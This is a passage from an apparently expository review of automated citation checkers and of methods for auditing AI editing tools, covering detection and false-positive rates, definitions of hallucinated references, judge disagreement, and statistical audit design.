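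Kim and colleagues attribute the change to the service behind the model's name, which a provider can alter without notice. They reached the model through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to providers, so the cause may lie there. Either way, a journal that had tested this checker in May would have had twice as many false alarms by September. Rerunning a fixed set of known references every few weeks would reveal such a change.

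### Database rules first, a model second

The best result in the HALLMARK table comes from a two-stage check. First, bibtex-updater uses fixed rules to compare each reference with database records. A language model then checks only the references that bibtex-updater can't settle, making up to five searches for each.

On the development set, bibtex-updater cleared 498 references, flagged 384 and passed the other 237 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 undecided. Kim and colleagues counted the undecided references as flagged, which gives a detection rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%.

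These counts suggest that Sonnet added very little. It cleared only two references, so flagging everything bibtex-updater couldn't settle would have worked almost as well. Sonnet was more useful on 152 correct references to biomedical papers. Bibtex-updater could settle only 29% of them, and Sonnet checked the rest. The two stages together had a false positive rate of 18.9%. By those figures, Sonnet cleared roughly nine in ten of the correct references that reached it.

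Kim and colleagues call the two-stage check's score an upper bound and leave it out of their ranking. One of them, Patrik Reizinger, developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so the benchmark's error types partly match the checks the tool runs. The choice of correct references also favours the tool, because nearly all of them had to appear in at least two databases to be included. The tool was therefore hardly ever tested on real works missing from every database, which are among the most common causes of false flags in practice.

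Some evidence suggests that bibtex-updater does more than reproduce the benchmark's labels. An audit found 52 real papers that the researchers had mislabelled as hallucinated, and the tool had accepted 40 of them. When three language models judged the same papers, their majority verdict was right for only a third.

### CiteAudit's agents and its two test sets

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another checker that works in stages, but this one uses models from the start. One model reads the reference from an image of the page. The system then compares the reference with those it has already verified, and accepts it if the similarity to one of them is above 0.92. This saves time, but it could let through a title with one wrong word. If no verified reference is similar enough, the system searches Google and reads the top results, and Gemini 3 Flash compares them with the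 reference. If they don't match, the system fetches a record from a source such as Google Scholar and compares again.

The researchers built two test sets. The generated set, made from official BibTeX entries, has 2,500 altered references and 3,586 correct ones. The real-world set has 2,889 correct and 467 faulty references from papers and preprints. The table gives rates calculated from their counts.

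| Checker | Generated set: detection | Generated set: false positives | Real-world set: detection | Real-world set: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

CiteAudit's system did best overall on both sets. It has an advantage similar to bibtex-updater's, because it applies much the same rule that the researchers used to label the references, which is that every key detail must match. Its reported precision of 75% on the real-world set also depends on the share of references that were faulty, which was 14%. If 2% were faulty, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of 27%.

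The false positive rates contradict Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets give consistent results. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in the generated set but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the real-world set. A likely reason is that references in real papers have abbreviations, missing fields and other irregularities not found in official entries. A checker that raises no false alarms on clean entries may therefore flag about half of the correct references in an ordinary paper.

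### Tests that contain only faulty references

The claim of consistency is based partly on a statistical test of GPTZero, which detected 72.4% of the faulty references in each set. The test excluded correct references, so it could not detect the rise in GPTZero's false positive rate from 17% to 47%.

The same problem affects any test made up entirely of fabricated references. No flag can be wrong, so every tool that flags anything gets a precision of 100%. A program that flagged every reference without reading it would also get a perfect detection rate.

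Some real models come close to doing this. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, flagged 98.5% of the references in HALLMARK's development set. It flagged 99.0% of the faulty references, the same detection rate as the two-stage check, but it also flagged 97.9% of the correct ones. A test containing only faulty references would not distinguish the two. One of HALLMARK's sets is nearly all faulty, with 121 faulty references and one correct one, and Kim and colleagues report only detection rates for it.

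### Whether a real paper can be a hallucinated reference

All these rates depend on what counts as faulty. Kim and colleagues' benchmark and CiteAudit both count a reference to a real paper as faulty if a detail, such as the venue, is wrong. ICML's 2026 instructions are much narrower. They count a reference as hallucinated only if no document with a similar title exists, and explicitly exclude wrong venues, swapped author lists and a few missing authors. ICLR's definition also covered "egregiously incorrect" details, and ACL gave no definition.

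Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers on HALLMARK's public test set to see how much this matters. They picked out four types of error in which the cited work exists: a wrong venue, a preprint cited as a published paper, a shortened author list, and a preprint with the wrong venue and year. These make up 139 of the 519 faulty references. The scores below are correlations between a checker's verdicts and the right answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

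| Checker | Four types count as faulty | Four types left out | Four types count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.668 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.569 |
| bibtex-updater | 0.738 | 0.845 | 0.688 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.700 | 0.748 | 0.573 |

The two-stage check flags 99% of these references, and bibtex-updater flags 60%. If these flags count as false accusations, 16 of the 20 checkers change rank, and bibtex-updater moves into first place because the two-stage check loses more points.

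A narrow definition probably has a larger effect than this. Kim and colleagues describe the other ten types as works that don't exist, but several of these types also include real papers cited with a wrong detail. A reader could still find a paper if its reference had an invented DOI, another paper's authors or one wrong word in the title. Under ICML's rule, many of these references would not count as hallucinated either.

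The right definition of a bad citation depends on what the checker is for. A copyeditor wants to know if the venue is wrong, while a conference that rejects papers for fabricated references needs to know whether the cited work exists. A checker can serve both if it reports these two problems separately.

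## Checking whether a cited source supports the sentence

A citation checker can confirm that a paper exists and that its authors, year and DOI are right, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it, because a reference doesn't record what the author cited the paper for. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) gives the example of an article that referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

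Language models also produce such citations. *MagTrace* (2026) compared ways of having a model report the magnetic order of materials and cite sources. When the model cited from memory, 122 of the cited papers existed and had an abstract, and 21 of those abstracts (17%) contradicted the claim. The share fell to 5% with a single search and 7% with a full search agent. All of these papers would pass a check limited to whether the cited work exists.

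### How often people misquote their sources

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in medical texts. A "quotation" here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong. Major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all, make up 8.0% of quotations, and minor errors make up 7.8%. In another 5.3%, the cited source only repeated the claim from somewhere else. These estimates come from overlapping sets of studies, so they don't add up to the total.

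The studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The rate has not improved since the 1980s, although it may seem to have because an earlier review by the same researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%. But many studies report only how many references they checked, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. The new review corrects for this, and when Baethge and Jergas applied the same correction to the older studies, the total fell to 17.0%.

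Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, found errors in 39% of 3,063 citations to 100 highly cited papers. Their broader definition of error includes citations where a reader can't tell what the author is citing the paper for.

Even by the lower estimates, unsupported citations are far more common than fabricated references, so a flag from an equally accurate checker is more likely to be right. Suppose a checker detects 90% of faulty items and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. If 8% of citations have major errors, 44% of its flags are right. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, as estimated for PubMed Central, only about 2% of its flags are right.

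### From a sentence to a verdict

Researchers first set this task for software in 2020 with SciFact, a collection by Wadden and colleagues of about 1,400 claims written by experts and paired with abstracts. The software has to decide whether an abstract supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. A tool that checks a manuscript has more to do, because it has to find the claim and the evidence itself. Take this invented sentence:

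> Sleeping less than six hours a night causes depression in students (Lindqvist, 2021).

1. *Isolate the claim.* The tool removes the citation and keeps the rest of the sentence.
2. *Obtain the source.* It downloads the paper and compares the title on the first page with the reference.
3. *Select passages.* It finds two. The abstract reports that students who slept less than six hours had higher depression scores, with a correlation of 0.31. The discussion adds that the survey measured sleep and mood at the same time and therefore can't show which affects the other.
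4. *Judge.* The passages confirm the link between short sleep and depression in students, but not that short sleep is the cause. The sentence overstates the source.

A useful report shows the citing sentence and the relevant source passage along with the verdict. The author can then change "causes depression" to "is associated with higher depression scores" and keep the citation.

### Where each step fails

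When a sentence has several citations, it is hard to tell which claim each one is meant to support. If a sentence states that short sleep raises blood pressure and impairs memory, one source may cover blood pressure and the other memory. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) describes a tool that judges each source separately, so it can label both citations "partially supported" even though together they support the whole sentence. Mocan and colleagues' RefVerifier tool splits such sentences and gives each citation only the words it covers. On eight manuscripts, it assigned the right claim 86% of the time.

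Rewording the claim can also change its meaning. SemanticCite removes the attribution from "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" and keeps only the claim about exercise. If the sentence had said "suggested" instead of "found", this could remove the hedge and make a fair sentence look overstated. RefVerifier records hedges and judges cautious claims less strictly.

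Citation checkers can't get the full text of many sources. Mocan and colleagues' tool obtained it for 57.6% of 992 references, ranging from 86% in computer science and physics to 35% in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy, but the tool overlooked free copies of another 113. About 7% of the files it downloaded were not the cited work. For some paywalled papers, it retrieved only the first pages, which publishers show to everyone, and returned "not supported" instead of reporting that it couldn't read the full paper.

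SemanticCite uses the abstract when it can't get the full text. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) starts with the abstract and opens the full text only if the abstract leaves the claim uncertain. This saves work, but an abstract can appear to settle a claim that the paper's discussion qualifies.

Even with the full text, the tool can miss the right passage. RefVerifier's top three passages included the evidence for 98% of claims when it searched abstracts, but only 68% when it searched whole papers. Mocan and colleagues also found that GPT-5.6 Terra judged 72% to 73% of 100 biomedical citations correctly when people selected the passages, but 59% to 64% when an earlier version of the tool's search chose three passages.

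SemanticCite forwards only three short passages, about 250 words in total. It also processes only text, so it can miss a result that appears only in a table or figure.

A citation can pass a check even when the source merely repeats another paper's finding, because the cited passage does contain the claim. Sarol and colleagues label such citations a minor error but counted them as accurate when training and testing their models. Repeated citations of this kind can make a weak claim look well supported. Mocan and colleagues cite a study by Greenberg that traced an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. A tool could catch many of these cases by flagging any supporting passage that has a citation of its own.

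Finally, a model may approve a claim because it learned the claim in training, even if the passage doesn't contain it. An author can test for this by pairing a well-known fact with an unrelated passage and checking whether the model still labels the fact "supported". In *RefLens*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by giving the model the whole source and having it copy the exact words that support or contradict the claim. Ordinary software can confirm that the copied words are in the source, but the author still has to judge whether they are relevant.

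### What the tests measured

Lee and colleagues presented RefLens at AAAI 2026, an AI conference. After a demonstration, 35 students and researchers gave it an average of 4.15 out of 5 for information quality and trust. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of its verdicts were right, so the ratings only show that people liked it.

SemanticCite's best small model gave the expected verdict for 66% of its test citations. The expected verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which had read the same selected passages. The score therefore measures how well the small model imitates GPT-4.1 and doesn't account for cases where the search missed the evidence. Haan also left out sentences with more than one reference.

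SourceCheckup is a system that checks whether the sources in chatbots' medical answers support each statement. In a comparison with doctors, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other, according to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*. This is encouraging, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A consensus smooths out individual quirks, so each doctor would probably also agree more often with the consensus than with another doctor.

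RefVerifier's verdicts matched a single annotator's for 71% of the 145 citations in the eight manuscripts. The annotator apparently judged 118 of them to be fully supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 81%. RefVerifier is still more useful, because that program would never find an error, but the test contains too few unsupported citations to measure how often RefVerifier catches them.

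*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) introduces VeriCite, the newest benchmark, with 504 correct citations and 949 incorrect ones. They sorted the incorrect ones into nine types, such as wrong numbers, reversed findings and overgeneralization. They tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the best open models did about as well as the closed ones.

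The models had to label each citation as correct or name its type of error. Reasoning before answering raised their scores by an average of 13 points. When the researchers rescored the same answers only for whether they called the citation correct or incorrect, the gain was 1.4 points. Reasoning therefore helped the models more with identifying the type of error than with noticing that there was one. Errors that require understanding the source's meaning remained the hardest.

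VeriCite tests only the last step, because it gives models the relevant passage. Researchers made most of its incorrect citations by distorting correct ones. VeriCite has only 25 examples of partial evidence, too few to estimate the error rate for that type precisely.

### The same citations, different judges

The measured share of unsupported citations depends heavily on which program judges them. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five such programs on 208 claims from SciFact. This table converts their results into the two rates used for citation checkers.

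| Judge | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own check | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

The researchers then ran the programs on the same set of AI-written answers. Each program marked between about 3% and about 18% of the citations as unsupported, and Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference to strict programs rejecting good citations. When they compared three of the programs on 300 sentences, one program accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another had flagged.

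The rates in the table don't carry over to other material either. DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flagged 75% of the supported claims from SciFact, but at most 18% of all the citations in the AI-written answers, possibly because models stay close to the wording of the passages they cite.

Easy test cases can also make a checker look better than it is. Goo and colleagues set one program's threshold so that it caught 90% of unsupported citations in a test where the wrong passages came from elsewhere in the same paper. At that threshold, it caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the abstract is on the right topic but doesn't establish the claim. Human authors' mistakes are more likely to resemble the SciFact cases.

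### Why partial support makes accuracy uncertain

The sentence about sleep and depression would get different verdicts from different systems. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), a citation-checking competition, would label it "overstate". RefVerifier's "partially supported" label covers minor overstatements, but a strict reader might not consider a false causal claim minor. VeriCite has no category for presenting a correlation as a cause.

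Haan's examples show how hard it is to choose the right label. All three state a cautious finding as certain, but their labels differ. The claim that exercise "guarantees" a lower risk of heart disease counts as partially supported, the claim that coffee cures cancer as unsupported, and the claim that vitamin D prevents all osteoporosis as uncertain.

People disagree in the same way. Two of Liu and colleagues' annotators independently classified 49 distorted citations, and their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One reviewer who tried RefVerifier would have chosen "supported" for about a third of the citations it labeled "partially supported."

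*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o with human judges on answers from 45 submissions to a contest for AI search systems. Most of their disagreements involved partial support. Their verdicts matched 56% of the time when the people worked from scratch and 72% when they edited the model's verdicts. The increase may partly reflect people's reluctance to overrule a verdict they have already seen. But another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

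Agreement between models does not prove that they are right. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on biomedical questions, two model judges agreed well with each other (0.76 on the same scale) but less well with a human reader (0.29 and 0.51). The models flagged many citations that the reader had accepted. The models may have been too strict, or the reader may have accepted papers just because they were on topic. The reader was not a clinician and saw only titles and abstracts.

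Short claims with exact quotes are easier to judge. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people labelled 70 clinical claims, each paired with a quote from its source, as fully supported, partially supported or neither. They agreed on 64, and each agreed with the model judge on at least 62. This suggests that long sentences and unclear evidence cause some of the disagreement elsewhere. A tool can reduce that disagreement by splitting claims and showing the exact passage.

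A tool's accuracy can change greatly depending on how the tester counts partial support. Mocan and colleagues ran RefVerifier on four collections that have no such label, so they had to convert "partially supported" into something else. They scored the same verdicts both ways:

| Collection | Partial counts as supported | Partial counts as not enough information |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 91% | 65% |
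| SCitance | 78% | 60% |
| Sarol and colleagues' corpus | 72% | 32% |
| SciCiteVal | 66% | 39% |

On Sarol and colleagues' corpus, accuracy changes by 40 points depending on how partial support is scored, far more than the difference between any two models that Mocan and colleagues tried. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the tester explains the scoring. A journal could avoid much of the problem by asking for separate results on claims that the source contradicts or doesn't address, since people agree more on those.

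### Retracted sources

A retracted paper can support a sentence, so a tool that compares only the claim with the source's text will approve the citation. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had attracted a lot of attention online, and all had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of them, Gemma 3 27B missed 84% and DeepSeek R1 missed 88%.

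The models seldom made the opposite mistake. With full texts from eight journals, about 0.1% of their usable answers wrongly described an article as retracted. But even their correct answers often came with a false explanation, and for one sound article, a model invented a detailed retraction notice from a journal that had never published the article.

Looking up a DOI in a retraction database is much more reliable than depending on what a model remembers. Thelwall's articles came from a list kept by Retraction Watch, so looking up their DOIs there would have found all 161, but this doesn't show how many retractions the list lacks. Crossref distributes Retraction Watch's database for free.

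Models are better at detecting a retraction when the text states it. Three articles in Thelwall's comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and the models detected this in eight of nine answers. A tool can therefore help by fetching the publisher's current record, since an old PDF or a preprint may not carry the notice. RefVerifier looks for a saved copy before it searches online, and its reference check has no label for retracted work.

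The tool should report a retraction to the author and leave the citation in place, since the author may be citing the paper because it was retracted.

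## How to audit an editing tool

Published error rates belong to particular models, prompts and texts, so they are a poor guide to how a tool will treat the manuscripts of one journal or research group. An editor or author can find out by running the tool on text whose errors they already know:

1. Write down the task, the prompt, the model version and the rule for the final decision.
2. Prepare clean manuscripts, copies with seeded errors, and a reference list in which every entry is known to be right or wrong.
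3. Run the tool on each of them at least three times.
4. Have a program compare the protected items in each output with the original.
5. Have two people rate a random sample of the edits without knowing who made them.
6. Calculate the error rates and how far chance could have moved them.

### Fixing the task and the version

An audit starts by defining the task, because the task determines which edits count as wrong. Shortening "was something that removed" to "removed" is a good copyedit but an overcorrection in proofreading. The prompt is equally important, as Kim and colleagues found with their citation checkers.

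A model's name may not identify one fixed model. The provider can change which model the alias "gpt-5.1" refers to, while "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" refers to one dated version. An auditor should use a dated version if there is one, and save the date, the settings and every output. These details are easy to neglect. Of the 42 result files that Kim and colleagues released, only three record both the date of the run and the exact test data, and none records the tool's version.

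Auditors also have to set the decision rule before they see the results, because almost any error rate can look acceptable afterwards. They have to define the categories of edit beforehand too. August and colleagues had to add one during their analysis.

### Preparing the manuscripts

The best test manuscripts are recent, unpublished and from the field where the tool will be used. Their authors have to agree to the test, since the tool's provider will receive the text. Five manuscripts are much better than one, for statistical reasons explained below.

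To produce a clean copy, two people proofread the manuscript separately and somebody corrects everything they find. Their overlap also gives an estimate of what they both missed. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 20 in common. The second reader found 20 of the first reader's 30, or two thirds. If the second reader's 24 are also two thirds of all the errors, the total is:

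> 30 × 24 / 20 = 36

The two readers found 34 different errors between them (30 + 24 − 20) out of an estimated 36, so about two remain. An edit to the "clean" copy that looks unnecessary may therefore correct one of them.

The estimate assumes that the second reader is as likely to find the errors the first one missed as the errors the first one found. That usually isn't quite true, because most people notice "teh" but overlook a subtle error of tense. The real total therefore tends to be higher than the estimate.

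Two similar language models break the assumption more badly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false one. The formula they use works equally well for missed errors. If the models miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

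> share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

In their tests, the correlation between the models' answers averaged about 0.25. The table applies that figure to an invented manuscript with 100 errors and two models that each miss 20.

| | Independent misses | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both models find | 64 | 68 |
| Errors at least one finds | 96 | 92 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 94 |
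| Estimated errors remaining | 4 | 2 |
| Errors really remaining | 4 | 8 |

When two models tend to miss the same errors, more errors remain, but the estimate of how many remain goes down. Choosing models from different companies helps only slightly. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, based on the models' internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same family. In another comparison, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. At least one of the two readers should therefore be a person.

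### Planting errors

Seeded errors should resemble those that authors in the field make, and marked-up copies of earlier manuscripts are the easiest source. The errors should also suit the task, so a proofreading tool shouldn't lose points for leaving a wrong sample size alone. The number of errors per page should be close to that of an ordinary draft, because models behave differently on text with few errors.

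It also helps to include correct passages that look wrong, such as an interview quotation that keeps the speaker's grammatical slip, an unusual surname, or a technical term that resembles a common word. If the tool changes one of these, it has introduced an error. The person who plants the errors keeps a list of their positions and the correct wording, and does not help rate the edits.

For references, the auditor checks the correct entries against the papers themselves and makes the faulty ones by altering real entries or inventing works. Kim and colleagues' 14 types of faulty reference are a useful checklist. Their invented DOIs used 20 non-existent prefixes and four styles, so that a tool could not just learn one pattern.

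Invented references need checking too. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write fictional references and had to discard about 12% because they were too similar to real papers. Even after that, they later found real papers among the references they had kept.

Testing a tool on only a few faulty references gives only a rough estimate of its detection rate. If a tool catches 27 of 30 faulty references, Kim and colleagues calculate that its true detection rate could be anywhere from 74% to 98%. If it catches nine of ten, the range is 55% to almost 100%.

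An audit needs repeated runs because the same request can produce different edits. August and colleagues sent one paragraph twice to their university's version of ChatGPT, and the two results differed from each other about as much as the university version's results differed from the public version's. Citation checkers that use a language model to split each reference into its parts can also give different verdicts on the same reference, because the model may split it differently each time.

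### Comparing protected items by program

A program should make the first comparison, because human reviewers get tired and the worst edits are often small. The program extracts the protected items from each sentence before and after editing and lists the differences.

| Item | What the program compares | A change it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Each number with its unit | "5 percentage points" to "5%" | Flags "twelve" to "12" |
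| Citation keys | The citations in each sentence | A deleted citation | Misses a citation moved to another claim in the sentence |
| Equations | The source code, ignoring spaces | A dropped minus sign | Flags the same equation written differently |
| Quotations | Every character between quotation marks | A "corrected" interview quotation | Misses paraphrased speech |
| Names | Names on a list made from the manuscript | "Perez y Perez" to "Perez and Perez" | Misses names that are not on the list |
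| Negations and hedges | Words such as "not", "without" and "may" | "may reduce" to "reduces" | Misses "not every group" to "not any group" |

The comparison has to go sentence by sentence, or it will miss numbers that have swapped places. The author can also list technical terms that must still appear after editing.

The program itself needs a test. Laban and colleagues tested the document-scoring programs they built for DELEGATE-52 by removing known portions of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. An auditor can make 20 deliberate changes to a copy of a document and see how many the program reports. With this test in place, a language model can reasonably write the program, since ordinary software, not the model, does the comparing.

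A person reads every difference the program lists and decides whether it is harmful. These cases get a separate count in the report because adding them to the random sample described next would make harmful edits look more common than they are.

### Rating edits without knowing who made them

A program can't judge whether a new wording is better, so people have to rate the remaining edits, using definitions set in advance. A *helpful* edit removes an error or, in copyediting, makes the text clearer. A *harmful* edit introduces an error, which includes changing the meaning or losing information. Everything else is *neutral*, including most overcorrections.

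The auditor draws a random sample from all the edits, removes any sign of their origin, and mixes in edits to the same manuscripts by a human editor or a second tool. Each item shows the old and new wording with the surrounding paragraph. At least one of the two raters should know the field, or a change from "demonym" to "denomination" may pass as neutral. Raters sometimes recognize a model's style anyway, so the auditor can check whether the blinding failed by asking them at the end to guess who made each edit and seeing if they guess well.

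The two raters need to work separately, because people tend to accept an answer that is already in front of them, and a discussion leaves no record of how much the raters disagreed at first. In August and colleagues' study, the lead author classified every edit first, and then a team of four that included her reviewed the classifications and settled disagreements by discussion. August and colleagues recommend outside raters for future studies.

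Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose they rate 200 edits by one tool:

| | Second rater: helpful | Neutral | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: helpful | 130 | 12 | 0 | 142 |
| Neutral | 10 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Harmful | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 141 | 51 | 8 | 200 |

They agree on 172 edits (130 + 36 + 6), or 86%. But both use "helpful" for about 70% of the edits, so they would often agree even if they rated at random. The expected chance agreement comes from multiplying their totals for each category:

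> chance agreement = (142 × 141 + 48 × 51 + 10 × 8) / 200² = 0.564
>
> kappa = (0.86 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.68 is respectable for a judgment of this kind, but it mostly reflects agreement on helpful edits. The raters agreed on only six of the 12 edits that at least one of them called harmful. An audit should report that count as well, because the decision depends on the harmful edits. If the raters disagree about most of them, the definition of "harmful" needs to be improved before the error rate is meaningful.

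### What to report

Five results describe a tool well enough to compare it with another:

| Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Introduced errors per 1,000 words | Harmful edits in a full pass, divided by the manuscript's length |
| Introduced errors per edit | Harmful edits, divided by all rated edits |
| Seeded errors fixed | Correctly repaired seeded errors, divided by all seeded errors |
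| Changes to clean text | Edits per 1,000 words of the clean copy |
| Reference error rates | Detection rate and false positive rate, with undecided cases counted both ways |

The number of harmful edits per 1,000 words and the share of edits that are harmful can rank tools differently. A tool that makes 400 edits to a paper, 1% of them harmful, introduces four errors, while one that makes 20 edits to the same paper, 10% of them harmful, introduces two. The rate per 1,000 words shows how much damage the edits do if nobody reviews them, and the rate per edit shows how carefully an author has to review each one. F0.5, the usual score for grammar correction, doesn't measure either rate.

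An audit's result can depend heavily on how it counts undecided references. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a checker on 100 references that GPTZero had confirmed as false. The checker labelled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and six verified. Its detection rate is 94% if "partial" counts as a detection and 66% if it doesn't. Neralla and colleagues give both figures but put the higher one in their conclusion. The test contained only false references, so it doesn't show how often the checker would label a correct one "partial".

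### How far chance could have moved the result

If six of 200 rated edits are harmful, the measured rate is 3%. Another sample from the same tool might have contained three or ten. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook formula works badly for rare events, and the Wilson interval is better. With p for the measured rate, n for the number of edits and z = 1.96:

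> centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.03 + 0.0096) / 1.0192 = 0.0389
>
> half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.0130 / 1.0192 = 0.0250

The interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. A paper with 200 edits could therefore end up with about three introduced errors or about 13.

A tool may make harmful edits even if an audit finds none. If 2% of its edits were harmful, the chance of finding no harm in 150 edits would be 0.98 to the 150th power, or 4.8%. A clean sample of 150 is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 2%. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the rate after n harmless edits is roughly 3/n. An editor who wants to show that fewer than one in 200 of a tool's edits are harmful needs a sample of about 600 edits, all harmless.

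Both calculations treat each edit as a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong when many come from one manuscript. If a tool misunderstands a technical term, it may replace it 12 times, and those 12 harmful edits result from one mistake. Another manuscript might not contain the term at all. Survey researchers correct for this with a formula by Kish. If each manuscript supplies m of the n edits, and ρ is the correlation between edits from the same manuscript, then:

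> effective number of edits = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 200 edits come from five manuscripts, 40 from each, with a within-manuscript correlation of only 0.05. They then provide as much information as 200 / 2.95, or about 68, independent edits, and the interval around 3% widens to 0.8–10%. At the same correlation, a single manuscript can never provide more information than 20 independent edits (1/0.05), however many edits it supplies. An auditor also can't measure the correlation from one manuscript, because that requires comparing several.

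Rating 20 edits from each of ten manuscripts is better than rating 200 from one. Similarly, running the tool three times on a copy with 40 seeded errors shows how much its results vary, but still tests it on only 40 errors, not 120.

### Using a model as the judge

The evidence for replacing human raters with a language model is discouraging, though a model could rate every edit for a few dollars. Laban and colleagues compared low-cost ways of judging damage with their detailed scores on 9,851 documents. The best was asking GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how well each document matched its original. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the detailed scores, which, when squared, means they captured about 40% of the variation.

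Many of those documents were easy to judge because their length had changed a lot. On the rest, which stayed close to their original length, GPT-5.4's correlation fell to 0.47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation. General measures of text similarity did worse. The paper's statement that such methods capture at most 25% of the variation is based on this harder group, which is the better comparison for editing because editing seldom changes a manuscript's length much. GPT-5.4 also tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

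A panel of models provides fewer independent judgments than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to judging whether an edit keeps the meaning. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By Kish's formula, the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. By the same measure, human annotators' votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three data sets. On the main data set, the models were wrong in 9% of the cases where all nine agreed.

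This also happens with questions that need specialist knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

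Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human ratings. They give a model two opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. An auditor could ask the model separately whether an edit keeps the meaning and whether it changes the meaning. The check reveals some bad judgments but misses any that are consistently wrong. In their tests, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' answers shared, depending on the data set and conditions.

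A model judge is still useful if people measure its errors first. The auditor runs it on the edits that people have already rated, which gives its detection rate and false positive rate for harmful edits. Then it can rate all the others, and a correction turns its flags into an estimate:

> harmful share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the judge flags 80% of harmful edits, 8% of the others and 10% overall, the estimated share of harmful edits is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.80 − 0.08), or 2.8%. Reporting the 10% directly would exaggerate the harm more than threefold. Small errors in the false positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the rate were 6% instead of 8%, the estimate would be 5.4%, so the judge's error rates need to be measured on a large human-rated sample.

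### What invalidates an audit

*The model may have access to the answers.* A published paper may be in the model's training data, so the model can correct a seeded error by reproducing the original sentence. A tool with web search can find the paper online. GPTZero's list of false references is also online, with an explanation of what is wrong with each one. Keeping the test files private is not enough if they derive from public ones. Kim and colleagues withheld one of their test sets, but 109 of its 244 faulty references were altered references to papers that appear as correct entries in the public sets.

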